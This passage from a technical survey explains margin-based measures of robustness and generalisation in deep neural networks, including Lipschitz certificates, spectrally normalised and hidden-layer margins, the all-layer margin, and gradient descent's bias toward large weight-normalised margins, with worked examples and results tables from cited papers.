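Unlike the linearised distance, neither bound can exceed the true distance. The global bound for x³ is zero because the slope of x³ grows without limit. The slope of tanh(5x) is close to zero around x = 1 but reaches 5 at the boundary, and a global constant reflects only this steep part. Hein and Andriushchenko expected good classifiers to behave like tanh(5x), staying nearly constant over large regions with sharp transitions between them.

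Finding the steepest slope within a ball is a hard maximisation problem. Hein and Andriushchenko derived a computable upper limit on this slope for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation needed grows rapidly with further layers. They tested networks with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On average, the certificate from the global constant was 13% to 69% as large as the local one, depending on dataset and training method. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

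### Multiplying the layers

The usual global bound treats each layer separately. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of L₁ and the next by at most L₂, together they stretch distances by at most L₁L₂. For a linear layer, this factor is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can lengthen any vector. For ReLU it is 1. The product of the spectral norms is therefore a valid L for the whole network. This product only has to be computed once per network, and each certificate then takes one evaluation of the network and one division.

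The product can be far too large. Consider a network with two inputs and these three steps:

1. The first layer, diag(10, 0.1), multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1.
2. The second layer, diag(0.1, 10), does the reverse.
3. The readout returns the first coordinate.

The score is 0.1 · 10 · x₁ = x₁, which has slope 1. But both layers have spectral norm 10 and the readout has norm 1, so the product of the norms is 100, and an input at distance 1 from the boundary is certified only to a radius of 0.01. The product would equal the slope only if the second layer stretched most in the direction that the first had stretched most. With three such pairs of layers in a row, the slope would still be 1, but the product would be a million.

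Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, put local and global bounds in a single order. They use the Jacobian, the table of slopes of every score along every input coordinate, whose spectral norm is the stretching factor of the whole network at one point. In corrected form, their theorem puts the Euclidean input-space margin at or above m(x)/√2 divided by any of the following, from the tightest bound to the loosest:

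- the largest Jacobian norm within the margin's own distance of x
- the largest Jacobian norm over the smallest convex region that contains all inputs
- the product of the layers' spectral norms
- the product of their Frobenius norms, where a Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights

The paper multiplies m(x) by √2 when it should divide by √2. If a network's two scores are x₁ and x₂, the input (1, 0) is 0.71 from the nearest tie, at (½, ½), but the printed formula implies that no tie lies within 1.41 of it.

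Nobody can compute the tightest of the four bounds directly, because it requires knowing the margin in advance. The loosest, the product of the layers' Frobenius norms, is linked to the most familiar training method, weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights that shrinks those norms. For ten layers that each only rotate a list of 100 numbers, the product of Frobenius norms is 10¹⁰, while the product of spectral norms is 1.

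Sokolić and colleagues also connected these bounds to test error. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface and every training example has a margin above γ, then the gap between training and test error is at most of order 1/√(γᵏn) for n examples. Depth and width do not appear in this bound. However, halving the margin weakens it as much as dividing the number of examples by 2ᵏ, which is about a million for k = 20. For a linear classifier, the equivalent factor is about 4.

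In a small convolutional network tested by Tsuzuku and colleagues, the median certificate was 0.012, while the median successful attack had size 0.97. Most of this gap came from multiplying the layers' constants together, which gave a constant about 40 times their estimate of the true global one. Using one constant for every input added little, since the global constant was only 1.13 times the local ones. DeepFool's perturbations were 1.82 times larger than the size that the local constants would certify.

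They then trained the same network with the bound built into the loss, adding √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class so that the correct class had the highest score only if the certificate exceeded a chosen size c. The factor of 40 fell to 1.42, and the median certificate rose to 1.02, larger than the median size of the attacks that had fooled the ordinary network. Adversarial training did not tighten the bound in this way. In an adversarially trained version, DeepFool's perturbations were more than 2.4 times as large as the certificates from even the local constants, so this kind of margin can considerably understate the robustness of such networks.

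The method was less effective on a larger network. On a 16-layer residual network classifying photographs of house numbers, it lowered accuracy from 98.3% to 96.4% and gave a median certificate of about 0.029. Changing the architecture and training for a larger certificate raised the median above 0.08, but accuracy fell to 86%.

### The spectrally normalised margin

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, used the product of spectral norms for a different purpose, to bound the error on new data. For a network with weight matrices A₁, …, A_L they define the spectral complexity

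R = ( ∏ ρᵢ‖Aᵢ‖σ ) · ( Σ (bᵢ/‖Aᵢ‖σ)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

Here ‖Aᵢ‖σ is the spectral norm of layer i and ρᵢ is the Lipschitz constant of its nonlinearity, which is 1 for ReLU. To get bᵢ, subtract a fixed reference matrix from Aᵢ and add up the Euclidean lengths of the rows. The reference is zero for a plain network and the identity for a residual one, whose layers start out by passing their input along unchanged. The first factor bounds the network's Lipschitz constant, and the second corrects for how widely each layer spreads its weight. The spectrally normalised margin of an example is

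m(x) / (R‖X‖₂/n)

where n is the number of training examples and ‖X‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squared lengths.

The theorem holds for all networks of this form and all γ > 0 at once. With probability at least 1 − p over the draw of the training set,

test error ≤ (share of training examples with m(x) ≤ γ) + a term of order ‖X‖₂·R·ln W/(γn) + a term of order √(ln(1/p)/n)

up to further logarithms, where W is the largest width of any layer. If no input is longer than 1, the middle term is at most of order R/(γ√n), apart from logarithms. Neither the number of weights nor the number of classes appears outside the logarithms. The theorem concerns mistakes on ordinary new inputs, and there is no attacker in it.

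Two networks that compute the same scores can have very different spectrally normalised margins. With zero as the reference, the network with layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) has R of about 523. Replacing both layers with the identity leaves the score equal to x₁ but lowers R to about 8.5, so every margin grows by a factor of about 61. Rescaling whole layers does not change the normalised margin when the reference is zero, but other changes to the weights can, even if the network still computes the same function.

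Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 twice, once with the true labels and once with random ones. The network can fit both, but fitting random labels does not help it classify new images. The raw output margins had similar distributions, but after normalisation the margins for random labels were clearly smaller. The normalised margins for MNIST were far larger than those for CIFAR-10, in line with MNIST being the easier task. The weights kept growing during training, while the distribution of normalised margins stabilised. Weight decay did not visibly change this distribution.

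These experiments use one architecture and compare tasks that differ greatly in difficulty. They do not test whether the normalised margin can identify the better of two networks trained on the same task. The theorem does not settle that either, because an upper bound can hold for every network and still rank them in the wrong order.

Bartlett and colleagues left open whether their bounds could suggest a defence against adversarial examples. They described the margin as the distance an input must travel before its label flips. That is the input-space margin, but their theorem uses the output margin. As evidence for a link, they reported that uniform random noise of scale 0.15 flipped 5.86% of the labels of the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, compared with 0.04% for high-margin images. Random noise is a much weaker test than a worst-case perturbation, so this shows some connection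 between the two margins but not how close it is. They also asked for a proof that gradient descent finds networks with large margins, and asked whether an average could replace the worst-case constants of the nonlinearities. One later proposal, the all-layer margin, measures sensitivity at the hidden layers on the actual data.

### Networks built to have Lipschitz constant 1

One can also fix L before training rather than measure it afterward. If no layer can increase the distance between two points, the whole network has Lipschitz constant at most 1, and m(x)/√2 is a certificate. The network with layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) doesn't meet this condition, but the version with identity layers does, and its certificate equals the exact margin.

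Most designs use orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector. Brau and colleagues sort the designs in their tutorial by how they impose the constraint:

- A penalty in the loss pushes each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I, the condition for being orthogonal. It gets close but guarantees nothing exactly.
- A fixed formula turns unrestricted parameters into a matrix that meets the constraint. The simplest divides W by its spectral norm. Another repeatedly replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)), which moves a stretching factor of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999.
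- The optimiser moves only within the set of orthogonal matrices, so the constraint holds at every step.

The ReLU nonlinearity never stretches distances, but it discards negative values, and a plain stack of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot represent |x| at full slope. Many designs therefore sort pairs of values or take absolute values instead of using ReLU. Standard attention layers, the main component of language models, have no finite Lipschitz constant because they multiply the input by weights that depend on the input.

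A score whose slope is limited to 1 can in principle produce any decision boundary. For two classes, the signed distance to the boundary is a function with Lipschitz constant 1, and using it as the score would make the certificate equal to the input-space margin everywhere. Residual ReLU networks with constant 1 can approximate any such function on a bounded region. In practice, the slope of a trained network is below 1 in many places, and the certificate is smaller than the distance wherever the score rises more slowly than the distance. Some researchers therefore train networks to keep the slope at exactly 1.

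Constraining the Lipschitz constant to 1 does not by itself produce robustness, since the output margins may still be tiny. Designers of these networks therefore use losses that keep falling as the output margin grows, until the certificate reaches a target size. On the photograph where a perturbation of at most 0.07 erased the 56-layer network's output margin of 10.2, a network with constant 1 had an output margin of only 0.34 but a certificate of about 0.24.

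The proof also assumes exact arithmetic and a correct value for each constant. The power method, a common way to compute the spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certificate that is too large. Tobler and colleagues found similar exploitable errors in the reference code of one certification method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that radius.

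### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, report the highest certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 in their comparison of networks with Lipschitz constant 1. Their optimiser stays within the set of orthogonal matrices. They also replace convolutions, the usual way of combining neighbouring pixels, with shifts of the image by one position. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign.

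The network has 512 million parameters and was trained with extra images from a generative model. It classified 92.7% of unperturbed test images correctly. The table compares its certified accuracy at three perturbation budgets with that of an earlier network with Lipschitz constant 1, trained on the same kind of extra data, and that of a 2021 network trained without extra data. Each budget limits the Euclidean size of the perturbation, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

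| Network | Unperturbed | 36/255 (0.14) | 72/255 (0.28) | 108/255 (0.42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley Large (2021), no extra data | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| BRO (2025), extra data | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, extra data | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The latest progress has come mostly on unperturbed images, where accuracy rose by 5.5 percentage points compared with BRO. Certified accuracy at the largest budget rose by only 1.3 points. Certification is much harder on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. The two-billion-parameter version of the network had a certified accuracy of 41.2% on ImageNet at a budget of 36/255, and a version trained for a budget of 1 reached 22.4% at that budget.

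Adversarially trained networks come without certificates, so their robust accuracy is the share of test images they still classify correctly under the attacks tried. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, from a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images. That figure is for the max norm, with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value. Because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, a perturbation within that budget can have a Euclidean length of about 1.74, four times the largest budget in the table. A Euclidean certificate of 108/255 covers changes of only about 2/255 when every value changes at once.

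The 74% cannot be compared directly with the certified accuracies in the table because the norms and budgets differ. Even if these matched, accuracy under attack could be higher merely because it is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound.

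## Margins measured at the hidden layers

One can split a deep network in two after any hidden layer. The lower part turns an input x into a list of numbers h(x), its hidden representation, and the upper part classifies such lists. The upper part has its own decision boundary, the set of lists at which two classes tie for the highest score. The hidden margin of x at that layer is the distance from h(x) to this boundary, so x has a margin at every hidden layer.

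Distances between hidden representations need not match distances between inputs. For example, in a network with layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10), whose score is x₁, the input (1, 0) is at distance 1 from the boundary. The first layer maps it to (10, 0), at distance 10, and the second layer brings the distance back to 1. More generally, multiplying the weights of one ReLU layer by a positive constant and dividing those of the next layer by it changes the margin measured between the two layers without changing any prediction.

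The nearest boundary point in a hidden layer may also not correspond to any input. Suppose a network turns a number x into the pair (max(0, x), max(0, −x)) and subtracts the second entry from the first, which gives back x. The decision boundary is where the two entries are equal. The input 1 becomes (1, 0), and the nearest boundary point is (½, ½), at distance 0.71. No input produces that pair, because at least one entry is always 0. An attacker has to move the input by 1 to reach the boundary.

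If the layers below the cut have Lipschitz constant K, the hidden margin is never more than K times the input-space margin, because the nearest input on the decision boundary maps to a point on the hidden boundary that is at most K times as far from the original input's representation. A large hidden margin therefore guarantees robustness only when combined with an upper bound on K.

### Training for margins at several layers

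Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, built a loss that rewards margins at any chosen set of layers. For a training example with correct class y, a rival class i and a layer with representation h, the penalty is

max { 0, γ − (f_y − f_i)/‖∇f_y − ∇f_i‖∗ }

where the gradients measure how the scores change with h. The fraction is the linearised distance at that layer, and γ is a target. A correctly classified example at linearised distance d costs γ − d until d reaches the target, and a misclassified one costs γ + d. The loss combines these penalties over rival classes, layers and examples. Distances can use any norm of the usual family, and the researchers tried ‖·‖₁, the Euclidean norm and the max norm.

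To save memory, they treated the denominator as a constant when updating the weights, so each update widens the gap between the scores but does not directly make the network less sensitive. On MNIST, the full calculation gave almost the same accuracy. They also added a small amount of cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes.

With complete and correct training data, the new loss did not improve accuracy. Networks trained with it and with cross-entropy both reached 99.4% on MNIST, about 90% on CIFAR-10 and 78% on ImageNet. Differences appeared under harder conditions:

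- **Wrong labels.** With 80% of the MNIST training labels changed at random, the Euclidean version reached 96.4% and cross-entropy 93.9%. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean and max-norm versions led by 4 to 10 percentage points across the noise levels.
- **Few examples.** With 68 MNIST training images, the max-norm version led by about 3.7 points. With 1% or 5% of the CIFAR-10 data, the ‖·‖₁ version led by 2.5.
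- **Attacks.** When the researchers transferred perturbations of 0.1 per pixel from another MNIST network, the best margin network got 90% right and the cross-entropy network 67%. In a similar test on CIFAR-10, the lead was about 14 points. On ImageNet, a one-step attack of the same size left 44% accuracy instead of 33%.

On MNIST, networks trained for margins at all layers did better than those trained for a margin at the input alone, even against attacks on the input.

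The evidence on robustness is weak by later standards. The attacks were the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step along the sign of the gradient, and its repeated version. Both rely on the same slopes as the loss, and a network can have a large linearised distance even when the boundary is close, as tanh(5x) does. The targets γ in the loss were also not real distances. For CIFAR-10, γ was at least 5,000 at every layer, whereas two images with pixel values up to 255 can differ by at most 255 in the max norm.

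### Predicting accuracy on new data

Hidden margins have been more successful as measurements. *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions* (Jiang, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) used them to predict the generalisation gap, which is training accuracy minus test accuracy. The researchers trained 756 networks with different widths, regularisation and other settings. For every correctly classified training example in each network, they computed the linearised distance to the strongest rival class at the input and at three hidden layers.

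To remove the effect of rescaling, they divided each layer's distances by the overall spread of the representations at that layer. They then summarised each layer's distances with five statistics, such as the median and quartiles, and fitted a linear formula to predict the gap from the logarithms of these 20 numbers. The table gives the adjusted R², the share of the variation in the gap that the formula accounts for, corrected for the number of measurements it uses.

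| Measurements | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-10 | Residual, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four layers, normalised | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Four layers, not normalised | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Spectrally normalised margin | 0.73 | not tested | not tested |
| Input margin from the Jacobian | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

On networks left out of the fitting, the four-layer formula scored 0.90, 0.81 and 0.96. The Jacobian-based margin of Sokolić and colleagues did worse on these networks than always predicting the average gap. Jiang and colleagues point out that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the spectrally normalised margin, which comes from a theorem about upper bounds and was not meant as an estimate.

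The formula needs networks with known test accuracy to set its coefficients, so it shows that hidden margins carry information about generalisation but doesn't explain why they do. When the researchers compared a network with 55% test accuracy to one with 85%, the better network had larger margins at the hidden layers but slightly smaller ones at the input. This result doesn't support the idea that accuracy on new data comes from larger margins at the input.

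Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023), in *Input margins can predict generalization too*, found that margins measured at the input can predict generalization if the search for the boundary follows only certain directions. The nearest boundary point usually differs from the original image in ways that real images do not vary. In MNIST, for example, the border pixels are black in every training image, but an attacker can still change them. The researchers therefore searched only along the first three to eight principal components, depending on the dataset, which are the directions in which the training images vary most.

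For the linear score w·x with w = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1), the Euclidean margin is 2. If only the first coordinate may change, the distance to the boundary is 10/3, or about 3.33. For a network, the linearised version divides the gap between scores by the length of the gradient's component in the allowed directions. Mouton and colleagues repeat this step, as DeepFool does.

They tested this constrained margin on 550 networks from a 2020 competition, grouped into eight tasks. They averaged each network's margin over up to 5,000 training examples, then compared the networks' ranking by margin with their ranking by test accuracy. Kendall's rank correlation, τ, measures the agreement between the two rankings. It is 1 if every pair of networks is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if every pair is reversed, so without ties the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

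| Margin | Average τ over eight tasks | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained input margin | 0.66 | 83% |
| First hidden layer | 0.51 | 75% |
| Average of all hidden layers | 0.42 | 71% |
| Ordinary input margin | 0.24 | 62% |

On two tasks the ordinary input margin correlated negatively with accuracy. The constrained margin did poorly on one task, with τ of 0.23, and did not compare networks of different depths well. A follow-up, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024), examined two tasks on which the constrained margin had a large advantage. The constrained margin's predictive power fell sharply when the search used later components, and approached that of the ordinary input margin as the search included more components.

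A margin that predicts accuracy well can therefore be a poor measure of robustness. The constrained margin is never smaller than the input-space margin, and can be much larger, because it leaves out the directions a real attacker would choose. Mouton and colleagues found the boundary much closer in directions of intermediate importance, roughly the 100th to the 1,000th component, and suggested that these directions partly explain why modern networks are vulnerable.

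Hidden margins may be more useful for predicting robustness to milder changes to an image. *Pick the Largest Margin for Robust Detection of Splicing* (2024) compared networks that detect whether someone has pasted part of one photograph into another. The detectors with the largest hidden margins performed best when the images had gone through further processing.

### The all-layer margin

Measuring each hidden layer separately does not lead to a bound on test error as simple as the one for linear classifiers. Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, obtained such a bound by perturbing all layers at once. Let a network consist of layers f₁, …, f_k, and add a perturbation δᵢ after each layer:

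h₁ = f₁(x) + δ₁‖x‖₂

hᵢ = fᵢ(hᵢ₋₁) + δᵢ‖hᵢ₋₁‖₂ for i = 2, …, k

The all-layer margin M(x) is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖₂² + … + ‖δ_k‖₂²) for which the final scores h_k no longer give the correct class. If the network already misclassifies x, M(x) is zero. Each δᵢ is multiplied by the length of its layer's input, which is ‖x‖₂ for the first layer and ‖hᵢ₋₁‖₂ for later ones, so a δᵢ of length 0.1 moves the output of layer i by a tenth of that length.

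If two layers multiply a single number by 2 and then by 3, the score at x = 1 is 6. The perturbed score is (2 + δ₁)(3 + δ₂) as long as the first factor is positive. The smallest perturbation that brings the score to zero is δ₁ = −2 with δ₂ = 0, so M is 2. For a linear classifier with inputs of length 1, M equals the output margin, y(w·x).

For networks that classify every training example correctly, Wei and Ma proved that with probability at least 1 − p over the draw of n training examples,

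test error ≤ c · (C₁ + … + C_k)/√n · √(average of 1/M(x)²) · log² n + a term of order (log n + log(1/p))/n

for some constant c. The average runs over the training set, and Cᵢ measures the complexity of layer i, which grows with the size of its weights. A few hard examples do limited damage. If M is 1 on 99 examples and 0.1 on one, the square root of the average is about 1.4, while a bound based on the smallest margin would contain a factor of 10.

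### Why the layers add instead of multiplying

This bound, like the one for linear classifiers, depends on replacing infinitely many classifiers with a finite list of approximations. With the output margin, deep networks need a very long list, because later layers magnify any error in an early one. If each of ten layers doubles lengths, an error of 0.01 after the first layer can grow to about 5 at the output.

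The all-layer margin avoids this magnification. Suppose one replaces every layer fᵢ by an approximation that differs from it by at most εᵢ times the length of the layer's input. Wei and Ma show that M(x) then changes by at most √(ε₁² + … + ε_k²):

1. Take the smallest perturbations that make the original network misclassify x.
2. At each layer of the approximate network, add a further perturbation that cancels the difference between the approximate layer and the original. Its size is at most εᵢ.
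3. Both networks now have the same values at every layer, so the approximate network also misclassifies x.

An error in an early layer changes the margin by at most the size of the perturbation that cancels it there, whatever the later layers do. The list for the whole network combines one short list per layer, and the logarithms of their lengths add up to give the sum C₁ + … + C_k.

A sum of complexities does not guarantee a small bound, since M itself may shrink as networks get deeper. For networks with smooth nonlinearities, Wei and Ma prove a lower limit on M whose main part is

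output margin / √( Σ (sᵢκᵢ)² )

Here sᵢ is the length of the list entering layer i, and κᵢ is the most that the remaining layers can stretch a small change to that list, measured at x. Further terms account for curvature. The measured κᵢ can be far below the product of the layers' norms, as in the network with layers diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10). The exponential dependence on depth disappears as long as the measured quantities stay moderate, as they did in earlier experiments that Wei and Ma cite.

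### Robust test error and training

The argument extends to attacks if M(x) is replaced by the adversarial all-layer margin, the smallest M(x′) over all inputs x′ that the attacker can reach from x. This margin is positive exactly when the network classifies all these inputs correctly, and replacing the layers by approximations changes it no more than it changes M. The same proof therefore bounds robust test error, the share of new inputs on which some allowed perturbation succeeds. Earlier bounds for deep networks replaced robust error with a looser quantity that is easier to analyse.

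This theorem requires the network to classify every training example correctly under every allowed perturbation, which is a much stronger condition than ordinary training accuracy. It also requires the maximum of each sensitivity measure over all allowed perturbations, which is hard to compute.

Wei and Ma also designed a training algorithm to enlarge M. For each example, it searches for hidden-layer perturbations that raise the loss, with a penalty on their size, and then updates the weights to lower the loss under those perturbations. This resembles adversarial training, but with perturbations to the hidden layers instead of the input. In their experiments, Wei and Ma used a single gradient step for the search. For the robust version, they combined this algorithm with the projected gradient descent attack of Mądry and colleagues on the input. The table shows error rates for a 28-layer residual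 network.

| Setting | Usual training | With the all-layer method |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.82% | 3.00% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 8.17% | 6.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.85% | 17.78% |
| CIFAR-100, no data augmentation | 30.04% | 24.67% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack, 8/255 per pixel value | 45.47% | 42.38% |

Both networks in the last row were trained adversarially, and the attack took 50 steps from each of 10 random starts. Wei and Ma report the best validation error during a single training run, so the figures are somewhat optimistic for both methods. The improvements are consistent across settings, but error rates do not measure how much M grew. Perturbing hidden layers could also help for reasons other than increasing M, although dropout, which perturbs them at random, did not give the same improvement.

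The all-layer margin does one of the linear margin's five jobs particularly well:

| Property of the linear margin | All-layer margin |
|---|---|
| Equals the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction | No, but it gives a lower bound |
| Does not depend on the scale of the weights | Not in the simple form above |
| Has a one-line formula | No; Wei and Ma expect exact computation to be difficult |
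| Appears in bounds on test error | Yes, for ordinary and robust error |
| Gradient descent maximises it | Not proved; Wei and Ma use a separate algorithm |

The lower bound in the first row follows from the definition. Moving the input by z changes the first layer's output by at most K₁‖z‖₂, where K₁ is that layer's Lipschitz constant, and a suitable δ₁ can produce the same change. If z fools the network, then M(x) is at most K₁‖z‖₂/‖x‖₂, so the input-space margin is at least M(x)‖x‖₂/K₁. In the example with weights 2 and 3, this bound is 2 · 1/2 = 1, which equals the true input-space margin. With weights 20 and 0.3, the network computes the same score, but M falls to 0.3 and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.015. A more general definition weights each layer's perturbation separately, which can offset such rescaling in the bound on test error.

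Later work has used the all-layer margin mainly for such bounds. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) applies a variant of it to self-training, in which a network learns from its own predictions on unlabelled data. The variant measures robustness to a chosen set of input transformations.

### When the scores rank inputs by distance

The part of the network above the last hidden layer is linear, so the hidden margin there has an exact formula. It is the smallest value, across rival classes, of the gap between the predicted class's score and the rival's, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. If these norms are all equal, the hidden margin is proportional to the logit margin, which is the highest score minus the second highest. For a correctly classified input, the logit margin is the same as the output margin.

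In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) ask whether the logit margin can identify inputs close to the decision boundary. They call a network margin-consistent if ranking inputs by logit margin gives the same order as ranking them by input-space margin. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every perturbation budget ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the inputs whose classification an attacker can change within that budget from the rest.

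They tested 32 adversarially trained networks on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They estimated each image's max-norm distance to the decision boundary using an attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation. The share of images with estimated distances above 8/255 differed from the robust accuracy under a standard set of attacks by an average of 1.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.5 on CIFAR-100. The last column below gives the share of robust images wrongly flagged as vulnerable when the threshold catches 95% of the images that are vulnerable at 8/255.

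| Networks | τ | Pairs in the same order | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 on CIFAR-10 | 0.68 to 0.82 | 84% to 91% | 13% to 33% |
| 13 on CIFAR-100 | 0.74 to 0.85 | 87% to 93% | 12% to 30% |
| Xu and colleagues' network (2023), CIFAR-10 | 0.43 | 72% | 83% |
| Ding and colleagues' network (2020), CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 64% | 83% |

The results also held for ImageNet and for networks trained against Euclidean attacks. Both exceptions were trained with methods designed to increase the distance to the boundary directly. For these two networks, using the exact hidden margin instead of the logit margin barely helped, raising τ to 0.45 and 0.32. Two networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that training for distance does not necessarily make the scores a better guide to it.

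Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the hidden layers stretch distances by about the same factor near every input, at least in the directions that lead to the boundary. They found support for this in the distance between an image's last-layer representation and that of its nearest adversarial example, which correlated with both margins. A small Lipschitz constant would not be enough for consistency, because the larger logit margin can still belong to the input closer to the boundary. With a constant of 1, one input may have a logit margin of 1 at distance 1 from the boundary while another has 0.5 at distance 2. The strength of the correlation between the two margins also did not depend on robust accuracy.

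For the two exceptions, they trained a small network that takes the last hidden layer as input and predicts the distance, using estimated distances for 5,000 training images. This raised τ from 0.43 to 0.62 and from 0.28 to 0.57. The hidden representation therefore contained information about distance that the logit margin lacked.

Where consistency is high, the logit margin can identify vulnerable inputs with little computation. Attacking only 500 images was enough to set a threshold and estimate robust accuracy on the whole test set. But the logit margin ranks inputs within one network and does not measure their distance from the decision boundary. The threshold that caught 95% of vulnerable CIFAR-10 images was 1.69 for one network and 11.04 for another, so comparing logit margins between networks is a poor way to tell which is more robust.

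A high correlation also does not certify robustness. The distances come from attacks, which can miss closer boundary points, and Ngnawé and colleagues did not test inputs designed to have a large logit margin while lying near the boundary. They also warn that very long training may destroy the property, because the representations of each class tend to collapse towards a single point. The result does not cover networks without adversarial training, since almost all their inputs are vulnerable at the usual perturbation budgets.

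The logit margin's guarantee covers changes in the scores, not in the input. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves that a correct prediction stays correct if every class's score changes by less than half the margin. With a margin of 2, for example, every score can change by 0.9 without altering the prediction.

Researchers also use the output margin to choose which training examples to perturb when perturbing all of them would take too much computation. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) calls it a common measure for this and cites a 2025 method by Ye and colleagues that ranks examples by it. Ngnawé and colleagues measured their correlations on test images and fully trained networks, so their results do not establish that the ranking reflects distance while a network is still learning.

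## Margin divided by the size of the weights, and how training enlarges it

Wei and Ma needed a separate algorithm to enlarge the all-layer margin. Plain gradient descent instead enlarges the weight-normalised margin, which is the smallest output margin on the training set divided by a power of the overall size of the weights. The other margins lack this link to ordinary training. However, the weight-normalised margin is scaled by the size of the weights, while an attacker changes the inputs. In the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, Vardi (2022) calls margin maximisation for nonlinear classifiers "generally not well-defined" and describes the known results as margin maximisation in the space of weights.

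### Homogeneous networks

A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights θ by any positive number c multiplies its output by c to the power L:

f(cθ; x) = c^L · f(θ; x)

For ReLU networks without shift terms, L is the number of layers, because each layer multiplies the score by one factor of c. A shift added to the output of a two-layer network breaks the rule, because the shift is multiplied by c while the rest of the score is multiplied by c². Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also break it, because the added input isn't multiplied by that layer's weights.

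For a homogeneous network and two classes,

weight-normalised margin = min over training examples of y·f(θ; x) / ‖θ‖₂^L

where ‖θ‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of all the weights in all layers together. With more classes, the output margin takes the place of y·f(θ; x). For a linear classifier without a shift, L is 1 and the formula gives the ordinary Euclidean margin.

A network with one input and two hidden units shows what the formula measures in other cases. Its score is

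f(x) = v₁·max(0, w₁x) + v₂·max(0, w₂x)

With w₁ = v₁ = 1 and w₂ = v₂ = −1, the network computes f(x) = x. The training points x = +1 (label +1) and x = −1 (label −1) both have output margin 1 and lie at distance 1 from the boundary. The four squared weights add up to 4, so the weight-normalised margin is 1/4, the largest that a network of this form can have on these points.

Doubling the input weights w₁ and w₂ and halving the output weights v₁ and v₂ leaves the score equal to x and the distance equal to 1. But the squared weights now add up to 4 + 4 + ¼ + ¼ = 8.5, so the weight-normalised margin falls to 1/8.5, or about 0.12.

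Training can reverse this fall while the boundary stays at 0. Vardi describes a result of Du and colleagues that the difference between the squared norms of neighbouring layers never changes under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. In the rescaled network the difference is 8 − 0.5 = 7.5. When the output layer's squared norm reaches 100, the input layer's is 107.5, so the layers are almost balanced and the weight-normalised margin is back to 0.2498.

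*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) also defines a version that divides by the product of the layers' norms. This version is 0.5 for both networks above, so it removes the effect of rescaling whole layers. Rescaling a single hidden unit still changes it. Doubling w₁ and halving v₁ in the original network lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4, again without changing the function.

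### What Lyu and Li proved

The main theorem of Lyu and Li has four conditions:

- The network is homogeneous and meets a mild regularity condition that ReLU networks satisfy.
- The loss falls off exponentially as the output margin grows. The logistic loss and cross-entropy both do this.
- At some moment the training loss is low enough to guarantee that the network classifies every training example correctly. If the loss is the sum of e^(−y·f) over the examples, the threshold is 1, because a single misclassified example costs at least that much.
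- Training follows gradient flow. The proof also covers gradient descent with small finite steps, but only for networks whose output is a smooth function of the weights, which excludes ReLU.

From that moment on, a smoothed version of the weight-normalised margin never decreases. The loss tends to zero, the weights grow without limit, and the gap between the smoothed margin and the exact one disappears. Any direction that the weights approach is the direction of a KKT point of the max-margin problem:

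minimise ½‖θ‖₂² subject to y·f(θ; x) ≥ 1 for every training example

Ji and Telgarsky proved in 2020 that the weights do settle on a single direction.

Solving this problem is equivalent to maximising the weight-normalised margin. If a direction has margin γ, weights in that direction must have length at least γ^(−1/L) to give every example an output margin of at least 1. For the two-unit network with margin 1/4, this minimum is 2.

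### Why the margin keeps rising

Tsilivis, Gronich and colleagues (2024), in *Flavors of Margin*, give a short version of the argument. Write qᵢ for the output margin of example i and S for the loss, the sum of e^(−qᵢ). The smoothed margin is

log(1/S) / ‖θ‖₂^L

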